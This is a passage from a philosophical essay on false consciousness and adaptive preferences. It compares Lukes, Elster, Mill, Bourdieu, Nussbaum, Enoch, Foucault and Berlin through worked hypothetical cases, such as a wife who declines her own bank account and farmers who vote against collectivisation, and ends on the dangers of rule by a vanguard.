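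Rosen also finds an inconsistency in the passage on ruling ideas in *The German Ideology*, where rulers form ideas that suit their own interests and the ruled passively absorb them. If interests shape what people think, the interests of the ruled should shape their ideas too. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster had raised much the same problem in his book on Marx, and Kogelmann calls it the "origin puzzle". Several views of how to organise society are usually in circulation, and some would suit the oppressed better and contain fewer errors, so the puzzle is why the oppressed would choose the one that harms them.

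### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster describes how desires can shrink without rulers doing anything to cause it. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster thinks people often do something similar. Wanting what they can't have is uncomfortable, so their desire for it weakens, which relieves the discomfort. This change happens "behind the back" of the person, who neither chooses nor notices it.

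Elster contrasts this with *character planning*, in which people deliberately change their own desires. A Stoic or a Buddhist who trains himself to stop wanting wealth knows what he is doing and approves of it. Elster also sets aside changes that come from experience, as when someone tries the grapes and dislikes them. People in all three cases would say that they don't want any grapes, so telling the cases apart requires knowing how they came to say it.

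Elster then turned to Lukes's suggestion, made in 1974, that the supreme exercise of power is to get others to have the desires you want them to have. He asked whether this was a functional explanation or a purposive one. If it was functional, Lukes needed to supply a feedback mechanism. If it was purposive, rulers would have to produce resignation deliberately. Elster thought this implausible because resignation is essentially a *by-product*, a state that nobody can bring about intelligently and intentionally because the attempt itself interferes. Trying hard to fall asleep, for example, keeps people awake.

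### Lukes's three replies

Lukes answers that Elster has given no good reason to think resignation is a by-product. He sees no reason why manipulation couldn't produce it, though he agrees that anyone who alleges manipulation needs evidence. Elster's point is strongest for states that people try to produce in themselves. People can't will themselves to sleep, for example, but a parent can deliberately put a child to sleep. When rulers try to produce a state in others, the attempt is likely to defeat itself mainly if the others notice, and rulers can hide it or start with small children. Elster has found only a limit on manipulation, so Lukes has the better argument here.

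He also replies that power can shape desires without anyone intending it, so it is a mistake to look only for manipulation. This is a reasonable point about the word "power", but it makes the explanatory problem worse. If a landlord sets out to make his tenants resigned, his intention explains why their resignation suits him. If nobody intended it, we need another explanation for the fit between their beliefs and his interests, which could be a coincidence.

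Lukes's remaining reply is that feedback mechanisms may exist. He names none here, but one example would be a landlord who gives money every year to the churches in parishes where tenants paid their rent on time, with no theory about why they paid. If sermons on obedience make tenants pay more reliably, his money will go mostly to priests who preach them, and after twenty years there will be more such sermons. The benefit to the landlord would then help cause what his tenants believe. Historians could check his account books to see whether the donations followed the rents, and might be able to tell from parish records whether the rents followed the sermons. Lukes is right that such mechanisms are possible, but we can't use one to explain people's beliefs until someone finds evidence that it operated.

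### Control of information

The mechanism usually proposed is ownership of the press, the schools and the churches. According to Kogelmann, many critical theorists repeat this answer and hardly anyone examines it. He objects that owners compete. As a class, they might be better off if none of their newspapers criticized the existing order, but each owner can make money by selling criticism to readers who want it. So if every paper defends the order, most readers must already have been inclined to hear it defended.

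This argument is good for countries that have a free press with many owners, but it has little force where a government can close a newspaper or write every school's history textbook. Some of the most plausible cases of false consciousness come from such places.

Kogelmann's evidence on propaganda applies more widely. Maja Adena and colleagues found that radio in Nazi Germany increased anti-Semitism in areas with a history of it. In areas without that history, a substantial increase in radio access (one standard deviation) led to 28% fewer deportations of Jews and 45% fewer letters to a Nazi propaganda paper. In north-eastern Ukraine in 2014, Russian television increased the vote for pro-Russian candidates in sympathetic districts but reduced it where they had previously received less than 30%. When Fox News reached some American towns before the 2000 election, support for George W. Bush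 rose by 2.6% among Republicans and fell by 0.5% among Democrats.

Broadcasts therefore seem to strengthen views that people already hold, and can put off those who disagree. But the listeners were mostly adults who had formed their views before the broadcasts began. The German study doesn't show where the older anti-Semitism came from, and generations of preachers and teachers may be partly responsible. To test that, researchers would need two similar populations that could read and hear different things from childhood because of something unrelated to their opinions, such as a border drawn by a foreign army. They would also need to know what people said in private as adults.

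### Upbringing

John Stuart Mill gave one of the best accounts of how upbringing might shape what people want. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), which Lukes quotes at length, he says that most masters relied on fear to keep slaves obedient, but men wanted more than obedience from women. According to Mill, they wanted "not a forced slave but a willing one", and they used the whole of education to make women willing.

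Mill argued that three things made pleasing men the main aim of a girl's education. Men and women are attracted to each other, a Victorian wife depended on her husband for every pleasure and privilege, and a woman could generally gain respect or social position only through a man. In his view, men then took advantage of this by treating meekness and submission as a large part of what made a woman attractive.

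Mill's explanation is much better than saying that "socialisation" made women meek. Lukes complains that such words often hide the lack of an explanation. Mill supplies the link that Elster asked for. Men benefited from meek wives, controlled the rewards, and rewarded meekness. A mother who wanted her daughter to marry well therefore had a reason to teach her to be meek, even if the mother thought the arrangement unfair.

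Mill calls women's condition "a chronic state of bribery and intimidation combined", which makes it difficult to tell from their behavior whether domination has changed what they want. People who are bribed and intimidated will behave meekly either way. Mill also knew that thousands of women had recently petitioned Parliament for the vote, so the education he describes had not worked on all of them.

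To separate the effects of upbringing from those of dependence, we would have to look at women whose dependence ended after their characters had formed. From 1883, wives in England could keep their own property and earnings. We could compare women who were 40 that year with women who were 10, choosing only those who later had money of their own. If the older women went on thinking that wives should submit and the younger women did not, upbringing would be a better explanation than dependence. If both groups dropped the idea once they had their own money, Mill's bribery would explain most of the belief. We would still have to allow for other changes in the thirty years between them, such as better schools for girls.

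### Habits of the body

In *Masculine Domination* (1998), the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu argues that domination works through *habitus* rather than through force or persuasion. Habitus is the set of lasting dispositions that people acquire from living in a particular social position. A girl learns how to sit, walk, look at people and wait her turn to speak, mostly without anyone explaining it. She comes to see the world through the same habits, so the social order that formed them looks natural to her. Bourdieu calls this "symbolic violence" and says that even its victims do not perceive it. In one of his examples, women among the Kabyle, a Berber people of Algeria, described their own genitals as ugly or deficient.

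Bourdieu denies that anyone plans the way domination shapes what people want, and he thinks it is very hard to undo. He criticises Marxists and feminists for expecting people to free themselves by becoming conscious of their situation, because he thinks the social order has trained their bodies to respond in certain ways when triggered.

Lukes admires Bourdieu's descriptions but doubts that the theory is "anything more than a suggestive metaphor". Nobody disputes that people learn postures and accents early and keep them for a long time, but it doesn't follow that they come to accept inequality in the same way. Lukes suggests that sermons, schools and television could explain many of the same habits, and that young women probably carry themselves differently after decades of feminism. If so, the habits are easier to change than Bourdieu claims. Lukes also finds the theory hard to square with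 Bourdieu's own political activism, since there isn't much point in campaigning against something that argument can't change.

Bourdieu's theory could be made testable. Researchers could record meetings that include women who sincerely reject the idea that men should lead. If these women still wait for the men to speak first, even though they would lose nothing by speaking up and aren't afraid to, the habit has outlasted the belief. To explain consent as well as manners, the theory would also need evidence that the habit affects what the women want, for instance that those who have it strongly are less interested in becoming chair.

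### Beliefs that comfort the believer

Kogelmann's answer to the origin puzzle is that the oppressed sometimes believe their rulers' ideology because they themselves benefit from believing it. Elster had been sympathetic to a similar view, that subjects believe in a ruler's superiority because the belief benefits them, although it also benefits the ruler.

One benefit is self-respect. A woman who gave up her career to raise children may find it painful to ask why she had to be the one. If she believes that a woman's proper place is at home, she doesn't need to ask. A worker who thinks his wage is fair doesn't have to see himself as being used.

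The other benefit is motivation, for which Kogelmann relies on models by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole. About 60% of Americans think the poor are lazy, compared with 26% of Europeans, although the chances of moving up seem to be similar. Between 1984 and 1999, 34% of Americans in the middle fifth of incomes rose to a higher fifth, compared with 31% of Germans in the middle fifth. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that where the state gives little help, people need to work hard, and they work harder if they believe that effort decides who succeeds. That belief also leads them to vote for low taxes, so the state continues to give little help.

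This is a complete feedback mechanism, but Bénabou and Tirole describe a matching one in Europe, where people who pay high taxes have a reason to believe that public services are essential, and then vote to keep them. The loop would preserve whatever arrangement a country already had, including one that benefits the poor. It can explain why a belief and an institution sustain each other, but it gives no reason to expect the belief to favour rulers. The model also doesn't establish that Americans formed their opinions this way.

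Wanting to believe something is not enough to make a person believe it. Kogelmann argues that people look for evidence as lawyers do, collecting what helps their case and avoiding the rest. Most people at risk of Huntington's disease, an incurable inherited disorder, never take the test, and they greatly underestimate their risk. But those who take it and get bad news plan their lives accordingly. Comfortable beliefs seem to survive mainly where people can avoid the evidence against them. A slave, or a woman whom the law barred from most professions, could hardly believe that the law treated everyone equally. But the woman might still think that the roles of men and women were "natural", because that claim is so vague that little counts against it.

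Rosen doubts that false beliefs often benefit the people who hold them. A gambler may feel better believing that the roulette wheel will stop at his number, but he will lose money if he bets on it. Kogelmann has a good reply, which is that mistaken political beliefs usually do little harm to the person who holds them. A worker who wrongly thinks her wage is fair loses almost nothing if she could not have raised it on her own. We should therefore expect more comforting errors about matters that people can't change by themselves than about their own rent or health. If that is right, this mechanism fits beliefs about the fairness of society much better than it fits the widows of Singur.

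Kogelmann argues that if critics of ideology persuade a few people to give up a comforting belief and the system survives, those people lose the comfort and gain nothing. He says he doesn't know whether critics should sometimes keep quiet, or how they can reach people who choose not to listen. The risk is smaller where a person can act on the truth without others, as each of the lacemakers of Narsapur might have done.

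A test of the account would have to change how much people need the comfort without changing what they know. For example, workers who have just learned that they can transfer to a better factory no longer need to believe that their current one is fair. If they start to criticise it within weeks while workers who are staying do not, and both groups can speak without fear, comfort was probably part of why they praised it before. Large surveys have not found that people at the bottom generally defend the system more than people at the top, so the need for comfort can't usually be the strongest influence on them.

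### The woman at the brick kiln

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum described a woman in India who did heavy labour at a brick kiln. Her employer never promoted women or let them learn the skills taught to men, and she regarded this as natural and normal. Nussbaum attributes such attitudes to "lifelong socialization and absence of information", a phrase that Lukes says we need to unpack.

Suppose an interviewer asks the woman whether she would like to learn the skilled work, and she says no. Her answer doesn't show whether she ever wanted to. She may once have wanted to learn it, but stopped wanting it when she saw that no woman ever did, as the fox stopped wanting the grapes. Or she may never have wanted to, because her parents and the foreman had told her since childhood that women can't mould bricks properly.

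Power could be involved in both. If the owner closed the skilled jobs to women, he took away the option, and she then stopped wanting it without being persuaded. Elster was therefore wrong to separate adaptation so sharply from power, since a person who controls other people's options can cause them to adapt without saying anything to them. But scarcity can have the same effect when nobody is to blame. If the kiln could not have afforded to train anyone, her wish might have faded just as completely.

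Opening the jobs to women and changing nothing else would help tell the two histories apart. Suppose 20 kilns offer women paid training. At ten of them nothing else changes, and at the other ten the women first spend a week watching skilled women from another district mould bricks. If 40% of the women sign up in both groups, the lack of access to the jobs explains most of the earlier refusals. If 5% sign up in the first group and 40% in the second, opening the jobs was not enough, and the women probably held a false belief about what women can do.

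Women may also refuse because they expect the foreman to punish them or doubt that the offer is genuine, and watching other women at work could reassure them on both counts. An interviewer would therefore need to ask them beforehand, away from the kiln, whether they thought women could do the work. A false belief alone is not evidence of power. To meet Lukes's double requirement, a researcher would have to trace the belief to somebody, for example by finding that it was much more common at kilns where the foreman taught it than at similar kilns where he didn't.

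The nearest thing to such a trial in Nussbaum's work is her account of women's development groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh. She reports that members who had once thought traditions of deference good quickly stopped thinking so. The speed is hard to reconcile with Bourdieu's "extraordinary inertia". But the groups gave women new options, information and companions all at once, so we can't tell which of these changed their minds. Lukes adds that the evidence is convincing only if no "third source" was putting pressure on the members. The organisers presumably hoped to hear that the women had given up deference, and some of the women may have said so to please them. Knowing what the women taught their daughters after the organisers left would help show whether their views had changed.

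## How to tell what people's real interests are

We can know exactly how a woman came to want something without knowing whether it is bad for her. A mother may use the same praise and scolding to teach her daughter to wash her hands and to be meek, though only the meekness is against the daughter's interests. Anyone who calls a preference distorted therefore needs a standard for judging it. The standard could be what is good for the person, what she would choose if she were free of the power in question, what she endorses after that power has gone, or how she came to have the preference.

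Suppose a wife prefers not to control any money of her own. She works in a shop, hands her wages to her husband every Friday, and asks him when she needs shoes or a bus fare. He rarely refuses. She has no savings. When her sister offers to help her open a bank account, she says she would rather let her husband handle the money. The sister thinks this can't be what she really wants.

### What is good for her

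On an objective account, some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Sen and Nussbaum both hold such a view of well-being. Lukes quotes Nussbaum's judgement that the seclusion of women in northern India is incompatible with "fully human functioning". Nussbaum also doubts that we should take a woman at her word when she endorses modesty and self-denial if she has no property rights, schooling or right to divorce, and would probably be beaten for seeking a job.

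This standard gives the sister a strong case. However generous the husband is now, the wife could not pay next month's rent if he died, left or turned violent. The sister can check this without knowing the wife's state of mind. The sister may not have to argue about what is good in itself either, because the wife may be wrong only about what Leiter calls an extrinsic interest. In that case, the wife already wants a secure home but has overlooked that she may one day need money to keep it.

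The main objection is that somebody has to decide which goods matter most. Lukes mentions fundamentalist Christians who refuse life-saving treatment because they believe it violates God's will and would damn them forever. They and their doctors may agree about every medical fact. Similarly, the wife may know the risk and think it worth taking for a marriage built on complete trust. The sister would then have to show that security matters more than trust, even for someone who disagrees.

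A defender of the standard could reply that people need only the opportunity to control money and are free not to use it. This is more tolerant, but if the wife could take back her wages any Friday and manage them competently, she has the opportunity, and the standard no longer gives us a reason to question her preference.

### What she would choose

Under Lukes's 1974 test, a person's real interests are what she would choose independently of the power in question. We would ask what the wife would do if her husband could neither punish her for keeping her wages nor reward her for handing them over.

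Ted Benton objected in 1981 that an outside observer still makes the judgement. Nobody can watch the wife choose under conditions that do not exist, so someone has to say what she would choose. Her sister will probably say she would ask for a bank account, while her husband will say she would be relieved to leave the finances to him.

Benton also asked how we would know that enough of the power had gone. If the husband sincerely promised not to mind, the wife might still worry about what her mother or her priest would think. We could imagine their influence away too, and then her upbringing, but by then we would be imagining a different person. A woman who grew up where wives had always managed money might never have married this man, and we could learn little from her wishes about what this wife wants.

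William Connolly proposed a more practical version in 1972. One policy is more in a person's interest than another if the person would choose it after experiencing the results of both. The wife could try an account for a year, so we would have less to imagine. But Connolly's formula does not require her to be free of her husband's power when she chooses. If he sulked all year, she might give up the account to get some peace.

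Lukes later took the view that real interests depend on the researcher's purpose. This makes these problems less serious for a social scientist, who can state the purpose in advance, but it doesn't much help the sister, who wants to know whether to drop the subject.

### What she says afterwards

We could also wait until her husband's power over her has eased and then ask the wife what she wants, rather than predict her choice. He might take a job abroad for a year, leaving her to manage alone. When he comes home, she may want to keep the account or may gladly give it up, and either way we have her own answer.

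Marcuse's problem is circular, because people must be free before they can judge their needs, but must judge their needs before they can become free. The problem is easier to solve when the power is specific, such as a husband's control of the wages. Someone can open a bank account for the wife without first freeing her from every other influence.

The objection to this standard is that people get used to new arrangements just as they got used to old ones. Suppose 100 wives who had no money of their own receive accounts, and after a year 80 want to keep them. This could show that their earlier preference was distorted, or only that they got used to having accounts. To help tell which, suppose another 100 wives, who have always had accounts, hand all their money to their husbands for a year. If 80 of them also prefer the new arrangement, the answers mostly reflect habit. If only 20 do, the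 first group's endorsement is much stronger evidence that their earlier preference was distorted.

Few researchers could run the second half of this comparison, and it would be wrong to force anyone into it. But some couples change in that direction on their own, for instance after a wife stops working, and researchers could ask those wives. Another limitation is that the answer comes too late to justify pushing the wife into having an account.

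### Enoch on how a preference forms

In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, the philosopher David Enoch (2020) looks at how a preference was formed rather than whether its content is good or bad for the person. As a liberal, he thinks consent matters a great deal, but he also thinks oppressed people sometimes consent to their oppression. He criticises Mill for treating the wives' voluntary entry into Mormon polygamy as enough reason for the state not to interfere.

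Enoch thinks consent matters because it is good for people to shape their own lives. He divides this value, autonomy, into two parts. *Sovereignty* means having the last word on a matter. *Nonalienation* means that one's own values or deep commitments determine the outcome. The two usually go together, but a person can have one without the other. If the wife had firmly resolved to save for a nursing course but her resolve weakened every Friday, a bank that locked up her wages over her protests would bring her life closer to her commitments but violate her sovereignty.

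Before judging a preference, Enoch asks what the person prefers it to. He imagines a teenager who most wants to be a composer, finds she lacks the talent, and becomes a philosopher. If she merely prefers philosophy to law, she has taken her second choice, and nothing is wrong with that preference. She has an adaptive preference only if she now believes she would choose philosophy even if she could be a great composer. The wife may likewise prefer having no money to quarrelling every week. This is a sensible choice between bad options, and it does not show that she would refuse an account if her husband were happy about it.

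Enoch thinks that a person who stops wanting something because wanting it hurts does so for the wrong kind of reason. The pain of wanting money doesn't make money less useful. He compares this to believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered to pay you to believe it. But he doesn't think this makes the preference any less the person's own.

Enoch considers a woman who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. In an influential view from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a desire is fully a person's own if it fits with her deeper desires, including her desires about what to want. This woman identifies completely with her sacrifice, so in Frankfurt's view she is fully autonomous. Enoch thinks this is wrong, because her lack of any inner protest may show how deep the oppression goes.

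He also rejects the idea that the preference is not her own because it is so bad for her. A woman might make the same sacrifice out of love where nobody expected it. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would not be fully that person's own. He also does not think it is enough to look for coercion or manipulation in the preference's history. Many deeply oppressed people have not obviously been coerced or manipulated, and he doubts that we can define either term without making moral judgements.

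Enoch proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if an injustice to the person shaped it in the appropriate way. In the fable, the fox's distaste for the grapes he can't reach doesn't have this problem, because nobody wronged him by growing them too high. If the grapes had been rightfully his and someone had moved them out of reach, his distaste would be less than fully autonomous. The more serious the injustice, and the larger its part in shaping the preference, the less autonomous the preference is. A preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway.

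The phrase "in the appropriate way" excludes cases like that of a kidnapped man who finds a piano in his cell and learns to love playing it. The kidnapping caused the preference, but Enoch thinks its injustice was incidental. He admits that he has no precise rule for such cases and relies on our ability to recognise them. He also accepts that people can make a tainted preference their own by endorsing it later, though perhaps only if they understand how the injustice produced it.

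If the wife's parents beat her whenever she asked about money, and she now wants none of her own, her preference is probably not fully her own, even if she is content. If she had her own money as a girl and finds budgets dull, Enoch's test gives us no reason to question her preference.

### Problems with the test

An obvious objection is that people disagree about what is unjust. Enoch replies that we rarely need a complete theory of justice, because clear cases are enough. Beating a child for asking about money is clearly unjust. But in a community where husbands have always managed the money, many people would deny that raising girls to expect this wrongs them. Enoch foresees such disagreements. He also accepts that, on some theories of justice, many of our preferences are not fully autonomous, but he calls this a worry about politics, not about his theory.

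His test also seems to cover some preferences we have no reason to doubt. Suppose a woman's first husband emptied her savings, and she now insists on having her own account. An injustice to her shaped this preference, and did so because it was an injustice. Yet she has learned something from it, and nobody would say that her wish is really his. Enoch could answer that she has since made the wish her own, or that "the appropriate way" excludes injustices that give people good reasons. The second answer is better, but it requires us to judge the woman's reasons as well as her history.

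Even when Enoch's test works, it does not identify anyone's real interests. If the parents' cruelty left the wife with no wish for money, the preference is not fully hers, but having no money might still suit her. The test can support a diagnosis of false consciousness, but we would need one of the other standards to say what she should have instead.

We normally have a reason not to interfere with people's choices, because the choices express who they are. Enoch argues that this reason weakens, perhaps to nothing, when injustice has shaped the preference, a conclusion he calls dangerous. But he insists that this gives nobody a positive reason to interfere. Interventions often fail, outsiders can seldom be sure of a preference's history, and the person's sovereignty is still at stake. When someone has chosen the best of several bad options, he says, taking that option away without improving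 the others adds insult to injury. He thinks the state should try to prevent the unjust conditions.

### Power as an intrusion

David West's *Power and Formation* (*Inquiry*, 1987) proposed another test of how preferences form. He thought Lukes had meant to escape paternalism but failed, because the social critic still seemed best placed to identify an oppressed group's interests. West argued that only people themselves can say what their interests are. They form and discover these interests in what he called *formative practices*, and power is an unwanted influence on those practices.

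The wife might talk about money with her sister, go to a savings club, or run the household for a month to see how she likes it. If her husband forbids the club and reads her letters, he interferes with activities that could help her work out what she wants. We can object to this without claiming to know what she would have decided.

West wanted to study existing practices and to consider the whole person, not only the intellect. He thought formation is always social but can still be free. He found useful ideas in Foucault and in Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who judged agreements against an ideal discussion free of domination, but he did not think either had solved the problem.

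West's account is more respectful than Lukes's and easier to apply where people know that someone is interfering with them. But it depends on the interference being "unwanted". If the wife agrees that decent women don't go to savings clubs, she may not want to go, and her husband's ban will not feel like an intrusion. West could say that she would mind if she were freer, but this brings back the hypothetical choice he hoped to avoid. He might do better to point out that as a child she did mind being beaten for asking about money. Enoch's test covers her whether or not she ever minded, but unlike West's, it requires a judgement about injustice.

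### One preference with four histories

The four standards give different results for the same preference, depending on how the wife came to have it. In every row below she has no savings, and only the cause of her situation differs. On the objective account, financial security matters more than anything she gains by going without it. The answers about what she would do are assumed for the example.

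| Why she wants no money of her own | What is good for her | What she would choose free of the power | After a year with an account | How the preference formed (Enoch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She finds budgets dull and trusts her husband | Bad for her | No money, as now | She gives it up | No injustice, so no fault |
| Her husband hits her if she keeps any | Bad for her | An account | She keeps it | No fault in the preference, because she is making the best of bad options |
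| Her parents beat her for asking about money, and she now believes that wives should have none | Bad for her | Depends on whether we remove only her husband's power or her parents' too | She gives it up | Not fully her own |
| Her family had no money to spare, through nobody's fault, and she stopped wanting any | Bad for her | No money, as now, because there is no power to remove | She keeps it | No injustice, so no fault |

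On the objective account, the wife is at risk in every case, so it can't be used to determine whether she is deceived, frightened or simply bored by arithmetic. The wife with the violent husband is only hiding what she wants. The one who grew up poor has adapted to scarcity, and a year with a bank account is enough to change her mind. Only the wife whose parents beat her is a good candidate for false consciousness, and the standards conflict most in her case.

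Her willingness to give up the account after a year counts against her sister's view, though not decisively, since a year may be too short to undo what she learned as a child. If she also understood why her parents had taught her this and still wanted no money, Enoch would have grounds to call the preference her own. Her sister could still think it unwise, but it would be hard to argue that it wasn't what she really wanted.

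### Foucault's objection

All four standards depend on somebody's judgement, and one can use the French philosopher Michel Foucault's work to argue that no judgement is free of power. *The Subject and Power* (Foucault, 1982) describes his work as a history of the ways our culture turns human beings into subjects, including through inquiries that claim to be sciences. If power helps to form the people who choose, we cannot remove its influence and find a chooser it has not shaped. Without her husband, the wife would still judge by what she had learned from her parents, her school and her magazines. The sister's belief that every woman should have a bank account also has a history, and banks gain from that belief.

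This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what people would choose free of all power. Lukes asks only what they would choose free of a particular power, and we can imagine removing a husband's control over wages while leaving the rest of society in place. Enoch accepts that outside causes shape every preference and tries to separate the unjust causes from the others. His judgements about injustice also have causes, but that alone does not make them wrong.

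The objection also threatens Foucault's work. Patton (1989), in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom*, reports the complaint that Foucault's apparently neutral descriptions of power leave him no basis for criticising what he describes. If the sister can't criticise the marriage because power has shaped her standards, then nobody can criticise a prison or an asylum either.

Foucault says that relations of power could not exist without points of insubordination, and Lukes cites him with approval for the view that power meets resistance. If they are right, the sister should look for signs of resistance, such as a few coins in a tea tin that the husband doesn't know about. The coins might be for his birthday present, so she would still have to ask.

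### Lukes and Harcourt

Lukes returned to the subject in a 2011 essay, *In Defense of "False Consciousness"*. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt commented on it in the same issue of the University of Chicago Legal Forum, in *Radical Thought from Marx, Nietzsche, and Freud, through Foucault, to the Present* (2011). Harcourt writes in his abstract, which the blog post *Looking For Like-ness* (2011) reproduces, that Lukes treats false consciousness and Foucault's *truth regimes* as mutually exclusive. A truth regime is, roughly, a society's way of settling which statements count as true and who has the authority to make them.

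The two ideas can seem incompatible. By 2005 Lukes had defined false consciousness as the effect of a power to mislead, and misleading someone requires a truth to lead her away from. Suppose that everyone with authority in the wife's town says that women can't manage money. If being true just means counting as true in that town, she is right to believe it, and nobody has misled her.

Harcourt thinks it counterproductive to use one theory to reject the other. He finds family resemblances between the Marxist theory of ideology, especially in the Frankfurt School, to which Marcuse belonged, and the historical criticism that Foucault adopted from Nietzsche. Critics of either kind could ask how the belief that women can't manage money came to seem obvious, who repeats it, and what it allows husbands to do.

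A history of the belief does not have to settle whether it is true. We can test that separately by letting women manage money and seeing how they do. The two inquiries can support each other, so Harcourt is right that we can accept one without giving up the other, but only the test can justify calling the belief false.

Harcourt goes further and calls for resistance to truth itself. He wants critics to unmask beliefs and enlighten people, then discard the ideas they used to do so, before those ideas become oppressive too. This is good advice about the sister's principle that every woman should control her own money, because the principle could become a burden to a wife who has tried it and doesn't like it. But the advice is bad when applied to plain facts. A wife who learns that the law lets her keep her wages should remember this, whatever she decides to do with the money.

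## The charge that the argument licenses rule by a vanguard

Critics have long suspected that false consciousness arguments mainly help people who want to give orders. Their main concern is the *vanguard*, a party or group that claims to know a class's interests better than its members do and to act for them. A government that is wrong about what its citizens really want can do more harm than a sister who makes the same mistake about a wife, because the government can send soldiers.

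Suppose a revolutionary party governs a country of small farmers and asks the 200 farmers of one village to merge their plots into a collective farm. They vote against it by 170 to 30. The party says that landlords and priests taught them to cling to their plots, and that they would join if they understood their situation. Even if this is true, it doesn't settle what the party may do about it.

### Berlin on the real self

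In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin 1969), a lecture he first gave at Oxford in 1958, Isaiah Berlin distinguished two ideas of freedom. *Negative* liberty is the area in which a person can act without interference from others. *Positive* liberty is being one's own master. Berlin had nothing against wanting to be one's own master, but he thought the idea had led to tyranny by a series of steps:

1. People sometimes feel enslaved by their own passions, so they speak of a higher self that ought to control a lower one.
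2. They identify the higher self with reason, or with what would satisfy a person in the long run, and call it the real self.
3. They come to think of the real self as something larger than the individual, such as a church, a class or a state.
4. Whoever speaks for this larger self can then force individuals to obey and claim that they are only obeying themselves.

The party could tell the farmers that they are wrong and that it will make them join for their own good. Berlin grants that such coercion can sometimes be justified if it serves a goal, such as public health, that people would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. But the party could also say that the farmers' real selves have already chosen to join, so nobody is forcing them. Berlin calls this a "monstrous impersonation", because it treats what people would choose if they were different as what they choose now.

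A party that admits it is using force has to justify it by weighing the farmers' loss of freedom against what they stand to gain, and Berlin insists that the loss remains a loss even if the gain is larger. If the party believes in the impersonation, it sees no loss to weigh, and it can say that a farmer dragged off his land by soldiers is freer than before.

Berlin adds that people could misuse negative liberty in the same way, by saying that the party interferes only with the farmers' false wishes and leaves the real farmers alone. He thinks positive liberty has in fact been easier to misuse like this, but he offers little historical evidence. Many tyrants have coerced people without appealing to their real selves. The idea is probably most dangerous when held by people like Lukács, who sincerely wanted workers to free themselves and would otherwise have been ashamed to coerce them.

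Berlin accepts something close to the diagnosis of false consciousness, since he recognizes that power can shape what people want. He rejects the definition of freedom as the ability to do what one wishes, because a tyrant could then free his subjects by conditioning them to give up the wishes he refuses to grant. But he objects to what people do after making the diagnosis.

### Three complaints

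Critics of vanguards tend to make several complaints at once, and these need different answers.

One problem with rule by a vanguard is that nobody can correct the party. If it loses a vote by 170 to 30 and treats the 30 votes in favour as insight and the 170 against as a symptom of false consciousness, no result could have shown that it was wrong. Polsby objected to talk of real interests for much the same reason. The objection applies equally to a professor who reasons this way but has no power over anyone.

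Another objection is that the diagnosis insults the farmers, who might feel insulted even if it were correct. The political scientist Colin Hay, in a passage that Lukes quotes, objects to picturing people as ideological dupes while an enlightened academic looks down on them from an ivory tower.

The remaining complaint is that a diagnosis of false consciousness gives power to whoever makes it. If the party concludes that the farmers are deluded, it can dismiss their refusal, which is the most obvious objection to its plan. A party that wants their land therefore has a motive to reach that conclusion.

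An argument can be open to one of these complaints and not the others. A health officer may say exactly what evidence would change her mind and treat everyone with respect, yet still create powers that her successor abuses.

### The premises between the steps

Diagnosing false consciousness does not by itself entitle the party to discount or overrule anyone, and the same is true of the health officer in Singur. To rule as a vanguard, the party needs a further premise, beyond whatever justifies overruling people.

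| Step | What the party does | What it has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Says the farmers voted no because of what landlords taught them | Nothing, if the evidence supports the claim |
| Discounting | Gives the no votes less weight | The votes matter only as evidence of what is good for the farmers, and the party has better evidence |
| Overruling | Merges the plots anyway | The party has a right to act without the farmers' consent, and force will do more good than harm |
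| Rule by a vanguard | Keeps the power to do this whenever it sees fit | The party will also know better on questions that have not come up yet, so nobody needs the power to remove it |

The premise for discounting people's stated views is more plausible when they disagree only about means. Berlin begins his lecture by saying that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are technical ones that experts can settle. If the farmers and the party both want the largest possible harvest, an agronomist may well know more than either about how to get it. But some farmers may want above all to work their own land without taking orders. An agronomist can tell them how much wheat they would lose by doing so, but not that they are wrong to accept the loss.

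A large enough discount on people's votes also overrules the majority, though discounting sounds milder than that. Suppose the party announces that it will respect the vote but count each no as one-sixth of a vote, because of the landlords' influence. The 170 noes then come to about 28 and lose to the 30 yeses, and the party can still say that it held a vote and followed the result.

The party needs a right to act against the farmers' wishes if it is to overrule them openly, and knowing better does not give it that right. Plato's diagnosis is much harsher than the party's. In Roberts's reading of the *Republic*, people who cannot govern themselves by reason have a duty to serve someone who can. But Roberts says this duty gives nobody a right to enslave them, because they must find and accept a worthy master themselves.

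The idea of a real self is useful to a vanguard because it seems to fill this gap. If the farmers' real selves have already consented, the party no longer needs a right to act without their consent. But even if the farmers would want the collective farm on reflection, the party has taken the decision away from them, and so violated what Enoch calls their sovereignty.

The requirement in the last row of the table needs the most argument and usually gets the least. A party that is right about collective farms in one village may be wrong about them in the next, where the soil is different, and it may know nothing special about foreign policy. Lukács tried to meet this requirement by making the party the bearer of class consciousness. Marcuse, in "Repressive Tolerance", relied on the few people he thought could reason independently.

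### The paradox of emancipation

The British social theorist Ted Benton raised a related problem in 1981, which he called the *paradox of emancipation*. Socialists want oppressed people to free themselves, but power may have shaped what those people want. The people will stay as they are if socialists respect these wants. If socialists override them, the people may end up free, but they will not have freed themselves. Benton did not think letting the group decide together would solve the problem, since a collective body can also distort what its members want.

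Marcuse had faced a similar circular problem. It is hard to escape if power has shaped every want of every member of a group, but few groups are in that position.

The farmers, for instance, have other wants that nobody questions, such as having enough to eat. If they refuse to join a collective farm because they believe that people on such farms go hungry, they can visit one and look at the grain store. They would be using one of their own wants to test a belief that the landlord may have given them, and they might find evidence for it.

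Speaking of what "the group" wants is also misleading, because it treats the group as having one mind. Roberts discusses the sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie, who asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant when they could simply stop obeying him. La Boétie's best answer was that the tyrant holds down most people with the help of a few who profit from serving him. Roberts points out that this describes some people helping to dominate others. Concluding that the people as a whole chose servitude looks like a fallacy of composition, the mistake of attributing to a whole what is true only of some parts.

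The 30 farmers in the village who voted to join can try to persuade their neighbours, which is self-emancipation in the ordinary sense. But if they lose the argument and call in the party to enforce their view, they become a small vanguard themselves. They know the village better because they come from it, but that doesn't give them the right to decide for everyone else.

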